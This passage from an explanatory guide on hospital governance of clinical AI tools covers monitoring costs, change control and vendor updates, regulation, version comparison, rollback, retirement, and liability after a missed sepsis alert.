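The third outcome needs care, because if five nurses misunderstand the same screen, the hospital should change the screen. For the last outcome, Shah and colleagues give the example of one patient's data contaminating another's when the cause is unclear. A hospital should suspend the affected function while it investigates a fault like that.

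The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because it depends on how willing people are to report. An audit can estimate how many errors go unreported. If auditors find 12 severe errors in signed notes and staff had reported three of them, perhaps a quarter of such errors get reported. Five reports in a month would then suggest about 20 severe errors. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, but it stops a committee from assuming that a month with few reports was safe.

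### What monitoring costs and who pays

Most of the cost of testing Hyperscribe was clinicians' time. Building and running the tests took 919 clinician hours and about $25,000 of computing. Shah and colleagues put the cost of one clinician-written rubric at about $29.50 for 18 minutes' work, or roughly $100 an hour. At that rate, the clinicians' time would have cost about $92,000. Once the rubrics existed, testing another version cost about $3,600. A language model could write a rubric for two cents, but somebody would still have to check that it rewarded the right things.

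For the sepsis alert, reading 100 charts a week at five minutes each takes 433 hours a year. The hospital could read a random sample of 50 instead, but the lower limit on the control chart would fall from 16% to 11%. If the true rate dropped to 20%, the average wait for a signal would rise from about five weeks to about 21. A better way to save time is to read every chart for the first three months, then read fewer, and return to full review after any warning sign.

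The vendor should pay for tests that serve all its customers, such as running a new version on a fixed set of cases, and give each hospital the detailed results. The hospital has to pay for work that depends on its own patients and staff, including chart review, audits of accepted drafts and responses to incident reports. The department that wants the tool should include those hours in its budget request. Otherwise the quality department gets the work without the staff to do it, and the reviews stop as soon as that department is busy.

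In Utah, the acne agreement makes the company fully responsible for monitoring. The company's service starts at $4.99 a month, and a Doctronic renewal costs the patient $4. At $150 an hour, two minutes of a doctor's time costs $5, so a careful review of every prescription could use up the whole fee. Both companies have a financial reason to move quickly to the stage where doctors review only a sample of prescriptions, so somebody with no stake in the fee should decide when they are ready. In the renewal pilot, the state requires detailed monthly reports and can change or cancel the programme. A hospital can apply the same principle by having the governance lead decide when to relax the review, rather than the department that saves money from it.

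## Re-checking a tool when it or its surroundings change

Monitoring detects a decline in a tool's performance only after it has begun to affect patients. When the hospital knows that a change is coming, it can test the tool beforehand. In a procedure called change control, staff record, test and approve any alteration to a tool before it reaches patients.

*Beyond overall accuracy*, an October 2026 paper on AI screening for tuberculosis, describes an update that would have caused trouble without such a test. Software from the company Lunit scores each chest X-ray, and people who score above a threshold go for further tests. The median score was 0.35 with the old version and 0.61 with the new one. At the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, so out of every 1,000 people without tuberculosis, the new version would have sent 769 for further tests, compared with 542 before. Resetting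 the threshold to give 90% sensitivity solved this, but the new version was then not significantly more specific than the old one.

### Which changes the hospital hears about

| Change | Example | How the hospital finds out |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vendor retrains the sepsis model | Vendor's notice |
| Replaced language model | The drafting tool's vendor switches to another company's model | Vendor's notice, if the contract requires it |
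| Edited prompt | The vendor instructs the tool to write shorter notes | Often only by noticing that the notes have changed |
| Moved threshold | The alert goes off at 30 instead of 37 | The hospital usually decides this itself |
| New equipment or codes | The laboratory reports lactate in a different unit | Another department knows and has to pass it on |
| Changed guideline | New advice on which antibiotic to give first | The domain expert follows the field |
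| New patient group | The hospital opens a maternity ward | Planning meetings, or alert counts by ward |

The vendor can announce only the changes it makes or knows about. The hospital has to detect the others, which can matter just as much. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, a 2025 study, researchers built models to diagnose breast cancer from ultrasound measurements, then tested them on data from the original imaging software and an updated version. Two of the models did better on the updated data and one did worse, although the models had not changed. A hospital therefore can't assume that better images will improve every tool that uses them.

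The simplest way to catch internal changes is to list each tool's inputs in the AI inventory. Before a department replaces a scanner, changes a laboratory code or redesigns a form, it searches the inventory for tools that use the affected data and tells their technical owners about the change.

Silent changes by a vendor or its language-model supplier are harder to catch. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a post by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells such testing, suggests running the same test every night. A hospital could do this with 20 stored cases. A sepsis model should give the same score whenever it gets the same inputs, so even one different score shows that something has changed. A drafting tool may word its notes differently on every run, so the analyst has to look for a fall in the number of acceptable drafts over several nights.

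### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the US, the maker of a medical device generally needs the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for specific changes in advance. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains the plan's three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether the software or a person will make the change, and whether every site will get the same one.
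2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the tests will limit the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Before each later update, the maker checks whether the plan lists the change and whether the new version followed the agreed methods and met the pass marks. If so, the maker documents the update and releases it without a new submission. Otherwise, the update will usually need one.

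The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan allows retraining to make it faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. The maker can release a version that is 20% faster and equally accurate, but not one for a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan didn't cover that.

One example is Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), the updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and the protocol required comparing it with the previous version in patient subgroups.

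The FDA's current final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025. Plans are optional, and most devices don't have one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one.

Plans fit generative AI less well because a maker can't describe in advance what another company will do to the language model its tool uses. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that US quality rules require makers to verify a device again after a design change, whereas a generative tool's performance may drift without any distinct change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that seeks comment on issues including how makers should detect and evaluate changes to outside models (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public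 Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The rules have not changed so far, and the agency's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 people and organisations responded, with competing advice.

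### What the plan leaves to the hospital

The maker tests an update against pass marks it set itself, usually on its own data. The maker doesn't know whether the old threshold still suits a particular hospital, or whether nurses will misread the new scores. Since the FDA doesn't review an update that follows the plan, the hospital may be the first organization other than the maker to check it.

The FDA recommends that a device's labelling state that the device has a plan for changes, describe each change the maker has made, give current performance and explain how users will learn of changes. The public summary of the FDA's decision should also outline the planned changes and how they will be tested. Before buying the device, the governance lead can read this summary and ask the maker which updates it expects in the next year.

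IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, describes a similar three-part plan. It calls for a mechanism that stops the maker from releasing a change that fails its tests. It also suggests matching the notice to the change, from a release note to an advance warning when staff will have to work differently. The document creates no legal requirements, and some countries don't accept these plans.

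Both the FDA and IMDRF allow for local changes, which give different sites different versions. Two hospitals using the same product could therefore have different models, and a published test at one would be weak evidence about the other. A hospital should ask whether its version is unique.

### Drafting and decision tools outside device rules

None of this applies to a tool that isn't a medical device. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that some tools for clinical documentation, care coordination and patient outreach may fall outside the FDA's authority. Software that only drafts visit notes or appointment messages is a likely example, but it could become a device if it starts recommending treatment.

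US law also exempts some decision support for health professionals. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA's January 2026 guidance explains that the agency considers whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgment, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A tool that lists treatment options from a guideline, with the reasons for each, may be exempt. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly is not. A sepsis alert is harder to classify, because a nurse who sees only a score can't check how the model reached it.

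The vendor of an exempt tool can replace the tool's language model without telling the FDA. The contract may be the only thing that requires the vendor to tell the hospital.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined and documented in the original assessment are exempt, much like those in an FDA plan. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be, and that the EU's separate medical device law has no directly equivalent concept. A provider may therefore have to judge the same update under two tests.

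This uncertainty discourages updates to models. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) reports that paperwork and costs often lead makers to sell devices with a model that never changes. The reform would add change control plans to device law, but these would help only with changes that makers can foresee. A significant design change would also end the AI Act's exemption for tools already in use, which gives vendors another reason not to update old models.

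### A procedure for updates

A hospital can use the same procedure in any country, whether or not the tool is a medical device:

1. The vendor gives 30 days' written notice of a new model, a replaced language model, an edited prompt or a changed default threshold, and supplies its own test results. Urgent security repairs can come sooner. The contract should also let the hospital keep its current version for a fixed period, such as 90 days.
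2. The technical owner enters the change in the version log.
3. The data analyst runs the old and new versions on the same stored cases.
4. The domain expert reads every case that the old version got right and the new one got wrong.
5. If the screen, wording or timing has changed, three to five end users try the new version on simulated cases.
6. The person responsible for that tier of tool approves, delays or rejects the update.
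7. The clinical owner tells users what will change before their next shift, in a sentence or two.
8. The technical owner keeps the old version ready and checks results daily for two weeks.

The version log should list everything that can alter the output. For the sepsis alert, that means the model, the threshold and how local data fields map to the model's inputs. For the drafting tool, it means the language model and the prompt. Each entry gives the date, the test results, the approver and instructions for restoring the previous version. The software should also record its version on every output, so that the hospital can find the affected patients if someone discovers a fault months later.

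Opinions differ on how much to retest. *PRIME 2.0*, a 2025 checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating every pre-launch test whenever someone refines the model. The evaluators in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) repeated accuracy tests after changes to the model's architecture, but considered them redundant after fixes to coding errors. Skipping tests saves time, but a small technical difference can ruin a model's performance, as the image format did in Toronto. A reasonable compromise is to run the stored cases after every change and add a full local test after the largest changes.

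| Tier | Small change, such as a corrected coding error | Large change, such as a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Technical owner | Department head |
| Medium | Technical owner, after the stored cases | Governance lead and a domain expert, after the stored cases |
| High | Clinical and technical owners, after the stored cases | Full committee, after the stored cases and a new silent trial |

Moving the threshold of a high-tier tool counts as a large change, because it alters how many patients the tool misses. The analyst can usually calculate the effect from stored scores, so the committee may not need a new silent trial.

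Changes outside the tool should also trigger a re-check. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy to campaign for audits of AI whenever its model, its training data or clinical guidelines change significantly, along with comprehensive annual reviews. The policy covers tools that insurers use to review care, and it doesn't bind hospitals. But the same triggers would suit a drafting tool that still recommends an antibiotic after the guidelines have changed, and an annual review can catch gradual changes that nobody announced.

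### Going back to an earlier version

Cao and colleagues describe an imaginary hospital where a tool that writes discharge summaries falls below its 95% accuracy minimum. The director blames a new template for clinical notes and returns to the previous version of the tool while the technical team repairs the current one. If the vendor can't restore an old version, the hospital switches the tool off and staff write the summaries themselves.

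Their example also shows why the team should find the cause of the errors before it relies on a rollback. If the new template caused them, the previous version of the tool might misread it too. Before rolling back, the analyst should run that version on about 30 notes in the new format. If it also fails, the hospital can restore the old template or switch the tool off.

Staff should rehearse a rollback in the test system before each large update. An update may convert stored data into a format that the old version can't read, and it's better to discover this before the live system has to be rolled back.

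### Comparing two versions on 500 stored cases

Suppose a vendor replaces the language model in a tool that drafts replies to patients. The hospital has 500 stored messages, and clinicians have written down what a safe reply to each must contain. Reviewers mark each draft as acceptable or not, without knowing which version wrote it.

| | New version acceptable | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
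| Old version acceptable | 412 | 18 | 430 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 442 | 58 | 500 |

The new version corrects 30 old errors and makes 18 new ones. The share of acceptable drafts rises from 86.0% to 88.4%, a gain of 2.4 percentage points. Only the 48 messages on which the versions differ can show which is better, and McNemar's test uses just those:

(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0

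The p-value is about 0.08, meaning that if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. The improvement therefore isn't statistically clear. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 5.1 points. The hospital would need about 1,300 messages to have an 80% chance of confirming a true gain of this size.

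The interval suggests that the new version is unlikely to be much worse overall. If the 18 new errors were minor and had nothing in common, the hospital could reasonably accept the update. But the domain expert has to read them first, because the test doesn't measure severity.

Suppose a pharmacist reads the newly unacceptable drafts and finds that nine of them answer the 50 messages from patients with kidney disease. If the errors were spread evenly across all messages, this group would have about two. All nine drafts recommend a painkiller that could harm the kidneys. The new version also corrected one old error in this group, so the group's share of acceptable drafts fell by 8 in 50, or 16 percentage points. For the other 450 messages, the number of acceptable drafts rose by 20, or 4.4 percentage points.

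The experts should hold the update, even though the overall result improved. Checking many patient groups will turn up some clusters by chance, but nine errors of the same kind point to a real fault. The vendor might find that the new model no longer receives kidney test results. After the repair, the analyst should rerun all 500 messages, since a repair can break something else. The analyst should also add new messages from patients with kidney disease, in case the vendor fixed only the nine examples.

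While the hospital holds the update, the old version continues to make errors that the new one would have corrected, so the governance lead should set a deadline for the repair. If the vendor can run both versions, the hospital could keep the old one for patients with kidney disease and use the new one for everyone else, but only after checking that the software reliably identifies who has kidney disease.

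The same version of a language model may write an acceptable draft on one run and a bad one on the next, so the analyst should also run the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 40 messages, much of the difference between the old and new versions could be random.

The hospital should also maintain the stored cases by adding ones from incidents and new patient groups, updating the expected answers when guidelines change, and withholding some cases from the vendor so that it can't tune the tool to pass the test. If every version scores 99%, the set has become too easy.

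### Frozen versions or fast updates

A hospital that freezes a tool's version knows that its test results still apply to the software it uses. Newer models are not always better. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (2026) found that later releases scored higher on average, but quality varied widely among models released in the same period. The study suggests freezing versions and re-evaluating before each upgrade.

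But freezing the software doesn't prevent drift. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites work by Vela and colleagues, who followed 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields and saw performance decline in 91% of them. That figure isn't an estimate for clinical tools, but it is a reason to re-check a tool even when its software hasn't changed. Freezing can also mean missing large improvements, like the one that came when Hyperscribe moved to newer language models.

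Security is the strongest argument against a long freeze on updates. Once a vendor publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to learn how to exploit systems that haven't installed it. The contract should require the vendor to supply security fixes separately from changes to the model, so that the hospital can install them within days. If the vendor bundles the two, the analyst should run the stored cases the same day. If the analyst finds a severe new error, switching the tool off for a week may be better than running either the unsafe update or the insecure old version.

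Frequent updates also take up the time of the staff who test them. If each test takes 12 hours, monthly updates need 144 hours a year and quarterly ones need 48. For most tools, a sensible policy is to install security fixes quickly, accept other changes once a quarter and make exceptions for updates that fix faults harming patients. Any freeze on updates needs an end date, because suppliers eventually withdraw old language models.

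### When and how to retire a tool

A hospital should retire a tool when it no longer does enough good to justify the work of checking it. Sometimes the reason is obvious, such as a vendor that ends support or a fault that nobody can repair. More often the case for the tool weakens gradually, for example because nurses ignore its alerts, nobody wants to replace a clinical owner who has left, or a new laboratory test finds sepsis earlier. At the annual review, the hospital should ask whether it would adopt the tool today, given the tool's current results and costs. If not, the clinical owner should have to argue for keeping it.

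Before switching off a tool, the technical owner looks for anything that depends on its output. A sepsis score, for example, might also feed a bed forecast or determine which patients a remote nurse reviews. The clinical owner then decides what will replace the tool. If nurses will go back to screening by hand, they may need training and time in their schedule. If another AI tool is taking over, it can run alongside the old one without sending alerts until it passes its tests, so that nurses don't get two sets.

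The hospital tells all staff the shutdown date, switches the tool off on one ward and then on the rest, and removes it from training materials and standing instructions. The technical owner closes the vendor's accounts and data feeds, and the privacy officer gets proof that the vendor has deleted the patient data.

The inventory entry stays, with the date and reason for retirement. The hospital should keep the version log, test results and records of individual outputs for as long as it keeps the patients' charts, because someone may ask about a patient's care years later. The quality department should keep counting late-recognised sepsis cases for at least three months. If they increase, the alert was helping more than its owners thought, or the manual screening isn't happening.

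## Who answers when a patient is harmed

A hospital with good change control can still miss an update that nobody told it about. If the update contributes to a patient's death, the clinician, the hospital and the developer may each have to answer for it, in different settings and by different standards.

| | Who judges | What they consider | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | A court, or the lawyers and insurers who settle the claim | Whether carelessness or a defective product caused an injury | Compensation |
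| Professional accountability | A licensing board or employer | Whether the clinician met the profession's standards | Retraining, restrictions or loss of a licence |
| The organisation's duty to govern | The hospital's board, accreditors and regulators | Whether the hospital chose, monitored and controlled its tools properly | Orders to change, fines or loss of accreditation |

A licensing board can discipline a nurse even if nobody sues, and a hospital can neglect its monitoring for months before a patient comes to harm. AI has probably changed professional accountability less than other kinds. The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society have listed five enduring responsibilities for physicians. Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) reports that the AMA still regards doctors' trust, judgement and ethical conduct as the foundation of patient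 care.

### A missed sepsis after a silent update

Suppose the developer of a sepsis alert installs a retrained model at a hospital on a Thursday night without the 30 days' notice its contract requires. The new model gives lower scores, so at the hospital's threshold of 37 it alerts about six times a day instead of 14. The technical owner is on leave, and nobody reads the daily alert counts from Friday to Sunday.

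At 22:00 on Sunday, a nurse takes the vital signs of a 61-year-old man who had bowel surgery two days earlier. His pulse is 112, he is breathing 24 times a minute and his temperature is 38.4°C. The old version would have scored him 44, but the new one scores him 31 and no alert goes off. The nurse, who has seven other patients, thinks he is in pain, gives him a painkiller and plans to check him again at 02:00. She doesn't get back to him until 04:00, when she finds him confused, with low blood pressure, and he dies on Tuesday.

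| | What they knew | What they could control | The main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | The vital signs, but not the update or the fall in alerts | When to check him again and whether to call a doctor | Three abnormal signs after surgery justified a call, with or without an alert |
| Hospital | It had the alert counts, but nobody had read them | Staffing, monitoring, the contract and the off switch | It had no working deputy for the technical owner |
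| Developer | That it had changed the model, and probably that scores ran lower | Testing, timing and notice | It installed the update without telling the hospital |

Any of the three could have prevented the delay, and small changes to the facts would shift most of the blame. If the man's only abnormal sign had been a slightly fast pulse, few nurses would have called a doctor. If the hospital had told nurses to stop screening by hand because the alert had replaced it, the hospital would be more at fault than the nurse. And if the developer had sent proper notice to an inbox that nobody read, the developer would have a much better defence.

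### What the family would have to prove

In a negligence claim, the family generally has to show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person or organisation would have, and so caused the injury. A US hospital is usually liable for the negligence of nurses it employs, and can also be negligent itself, for instance in how it monitors its equipment. A product liability claim is about whether the product was defective in its design, manufacture or warnings.

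The claim against the developer is usually the hardest to prove. According to Medical Brief, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School said patients may struggle to get information about how an AI product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or show that the product caused the outcome. He added that the defendants may blame one another or may already have shifted liability among themselves by contract. The nurse's decisions are in the chart, so the family can find evidence against her much more easily than against the developer.

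The family also has to show that the delay killed him. Suppose that of 100 patients like him, 20 die if doctors start antibiotics at 23:00, and 35 die if they start at 04:30. If nobody benefits from the delay, then of the 35 who die after late treatment, 15 would have lived with early treatment:

15 / 35 ≈ 43%

A court that requires the family to show that the delay "more likely than not" caused his death could reject the claim, even though the delay raised his risk of dying by three-quarters. Some US states instead compensate families for a lost chance of survival, so a loss of 15 percentage points would be worth $300,000 if full damages were $2 million. Even if the family recovers nothing, the hospital's board and accreditor can act on its failure to govern the tool.

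European patients may soon find such claims easier. A new EU product liability directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a developer can be liable for a defect that its update introduces. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the claim is likely true.

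### Few courts have decided such cases

*Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed more than 800 US tort cases involving AI or conventional software and found little case law on injuries linked to AI. One of the closest examples is *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a wrongful death case that reached Alabama's Supreme Court and involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

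If other courts follow that reasoning, a developer could protect itself by stating in its licence that a human decides. But the decision binds only Alabama's courts, and it concerned screening software rather than a model that changed without notice. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding the companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. That may be true of AI in general, but there are still too few medical cases to show a trend.

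### The AMA's framework

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published its framework for clinical AI liability, which builds on its recent guidance on governing AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. In its own summary, the AMA calls for "clear accountability to protect patients". Its main argument is that physicians should not have to serve as the safeguard against harm from clinical AI when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA also holds that human oversight can't make up for poor design or a lack of evidence (Yesil, 2026, *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits*).

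Two AMA policies make the division more specific. Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice* quotes the first, which the AMA adopted in 2019. Bettelheim describes the second, adopted in November 2026.

| Party | What the AMA would make it answer for | Where the AMA says so |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Clinical judgement, and use of a tool outside its intended purpose | Implied by the 2026 policy, which protects physicians who use a tool as intended |
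| Developer | Inadequate design or evidence | 2026 framework |
| Developer | Failure to disclose a product's limits and performance, or to carry enough insurance | 2026 policy |
| Developer | System failures and misdiagnoses by autonomous tools | 2019 policy |
| Health system, insurer or vendor | Harmful errors by a tool that it requires physicians to use | 2019 and 2026 policies |

The framework also opposes contracts that shift the developer's risk to others. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which a customer agrees to cover the vendor's losses. The AMA reasons that whoever can reduce a risk should have a financial reason to do so. In the sepsis case, only the developer could have announced the update, and a clause that made the hospital pay for everything would remove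 much of the developer's incentive to announce it.

In its 2023 principles, the AMA asked that physicians' liability stay limited and follow existing legal approaches. It now goes further and wants new federal and state laws. The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in the outcome, as do the other groups involved. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform, while the device makers' trade group opposes new monitoring duties that don't depend on a product's risk.

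A law that protects physicians from liability could leave some patients with nobody to claim against. In the Alabama case, the developer's licence left the decision to the doctors. If a law had also protected those doctors because they used the software as intended, the family might have had no claim against the doctors or the developer. Lawmakers who protect physicians should therefore also stop developers from using a licence to escape responsibility for their own faults.

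### Should the clinician have the final responsibility?

There are good reasons to leave final responsibility with the clinician. Patients know whom to ask, without having to work out which of four companies supplied the model. Courts and insurers already know how to judge a doctor's care. The clinician is also the only one of the three parties who can examine the patient, and the nurse in the sepsis case had enough information to call for help. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* quotes a panellist who said that physicians "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and who also wanted the law to require developers to explain exactly what their tools can and can't do.

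Responsibility may also make people check more carefully. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. But in a similar study by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Clinicians presumably resemble the pilots more than the students, so the threat of a lawsuit may add little to the care most of them already take.

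The main argument against giving clinicians final responsibility is that they often can't inspect the system or stop it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a paper first circulated in 2016, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if the operator barely controlled it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which the pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

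Lawton and colleagues applied a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that when an AI recommends and a clinician decides, the clinician's role can shrink to a quick sense check while the legal responsibility stays the same. The clinician is then liable for recommendations without enough understanding of, or control over, how the AI reached them. Lawton and colleagues also worry about the distress clinicians feel after harming a patient, and about how little time this arrangement leaves to discuss what the patient wants.

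Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* reports on a brief in *JAMA Health Forum* that describes a "no-win" situation in which doctors are supposed to rely on opaque tools yet remain fully accountable for the results. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then a leader of the AMA, told TechNation that it is misguided to put all the liability on the end user, though he could see why manufacturers would want that.

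Under negligence law, a nurse who does everything a careful nurse would do is not negligent, even if the patient dies. She may still be blamed, because her mistakes are easier to prove than a hidden change to a model, and even a careful reviewer will miss some errors. A fair division would make clinicians answer for what they could see and do at the bedside, the developer for the untested update, and the hospital for the alert counts it didn't read. This would also protect patients better, because punishing the nurse would not stop the next silent update.

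### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the US, juries decide many malpractice cases, so researchers have tested how the public reacts to doctors who follow or override AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories. In each story, an AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the decision harmed the patient. Participants then judged the doctor's liability.

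When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, participants did not judge doctors less harshly for rejecting the advice and giving standard care. These results don't support legal scholars' earlier fear that doctors would be safest if they ignored unusual AI advice.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed (652 people) or lung cancer (682 people). The researchers randomly varied what participants heard about an AI that had read the same scan.

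| What the jurors heard | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears show disease | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half of its findings are false | 49% | 73% |

Jurors were harsher on radiologists when the AI found an abnormality the radiologist had missed, but radiologists got little protection when the AI missed it too. Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case, but the effect was much smaller in the lung cancer case and could be due to chance. Each figure is based on about 130 people, so it could be off by eight or nine percentage points.

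A nurse who dismissed a correct sepsis alert would therefore want the jury to know that about 70% of the hospital's alerts are false. She can show this only if the hospital has kept its monitoring results.

In a later experiment by the same group, about three-quarters of mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only after the AI marked it, compared with just over half when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Forming a view first may therefore protect doctors legally as well as reduce their errors.

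These participants read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, get instructions from a judge and discuss the case, all of which could weaken or strengthen the effects. The radiology study also covered only missed disease, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and gave a harmful treatment. Even so, a doctor who reads such results could decide it is safest to order more tests whenever the AI flags something. The AMA has also asked whether doctors could be liable for not using AI at all.

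### How contracts and insurance change who pays

In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. Suppose the evidence in the sepsis case is stronger than in the earlier calculation, and the family wins $2 million. The court finds the developer 60% at fault, the hospital 30% and the nurse, whom the hospital employs, 10%. The family collects the whole sum from the hospital, which then seeks the developer's share.

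| Contract | Hospital finally pays | Developer finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant clause | $800,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Developer's liability to the hospital capped at one year's fees, here $150,000 | $1,850,000 | $150,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the developer for all claims from clinical use | $2,000,000 | $0 |

The family receives the same amount each time. It didn't sign the contract, so it can usually still sue the developer directly, and under the new EU directive a developer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured patient. The clause affects patients mainly indirectly, because a developer that pays nothing for a harmful update has less reason to test the next one.

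Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate these terms while they still have bargaining power as buyers. A reasonable contract would make each party pay for its own faults, exempt patient injuries from any cap on liability, and require the developer to prove each year that it has enough insurance. Proof of insurance matters because a small developer that promises to pay $1.2 million may have neither the money nor a policy to cover it.

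The hospital should also check its own insurance. Many liability policies exclude obligations that the policyholder took on by contract, so an insurer might pay the hospital's $800,000 but refuse the $1.2 million that the hospital agreed to cover for the developer. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Malpractice cover is usually separate, but the hospital should get written confirmation that its malpractice policy covers both the sepsis alert and the drafting tool.

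### What logs and recorded reasons can prove

In the sepsis case, much depends on whether the hospital can show that the old version would have alerted. To do so, it needs a record of which version ran at 22:00 on Sunday, the inputs it received and the score it gave, as well as a copy of the old version to run on the same inputs. If the hospital lacks these, the developer can argue that the patient's signs were too unclear for any version to detect.

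The logs also need to show who saw what. Yesil warns that many clinical AI tools read patient records through a shared account, which hides the individual user. The hospital then can't prove whether a failure came from the algorithm, its connection to the record system or the way a clinician used it. Yesil runs a health AI company and gives no figures for how common this is, but a hospital can check its own tools by asking the technical owner to identify who opened a particular output.

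Logs can help or hurt a clinician's defence. If a doctor signed a note with a wrong dose, the log might show that the note was open for four seconds. It might also show that the doctor had 60 notes to sign that evening, which is evidence against the hospital that set the workload.

A recorded reason helps most when it describes the patient. "Pulse 112, in pain, painkiller given, recheck at 02:00" shows that the nurse thought about the cause and made a plan, even if she was wrong. "No sepsis alert" suggests that she let the software decide. Nobody should edit the original entry after a patient has been harmed, because a secret change would make the rest of the nurse's account hard to believe. If she remembers something important later, she can add it as a late entry with the current date and time.

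### What to tell the patient or family

Hospitals in England have a legal duty of candour after serious harm. They must tell the patient or family in person as soon as reasonably practicable, give a truthful account of what they know, apologise and follow up in writing. In the US, the rules vary by state. Most states stop lawyers from using an expression of sympathy as evidence of fault, but fewer protect an admission such as "we made a mistake". Clinicians should therefore know their state's law before they speak to the patient or family.

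An AI-related error doesn't need a different kind of conversation, but the family should hear what part the tool played. In the sepsis case, a senior doctor who knew the patient could tell them:

- staff did not recognise his infection for about six hours, and the hospital is sorry;
- the hospital uses software that helps to warn nurses about sepsis, and it gave no warning;
- the company had changed the software three days earlier, and the hospital is investigating whether this made a difference;
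- the hospital has gone back to the previous version and is checking other patients;
- a named person will call them by a certain date with the findings.

The doctor should not blame the nurse or the software before the investigation is over. If the hospital says that "the computer failed" and the family later learns about the patient's vital signs, they may reasonably conclude that the hospital tried to mislead them.

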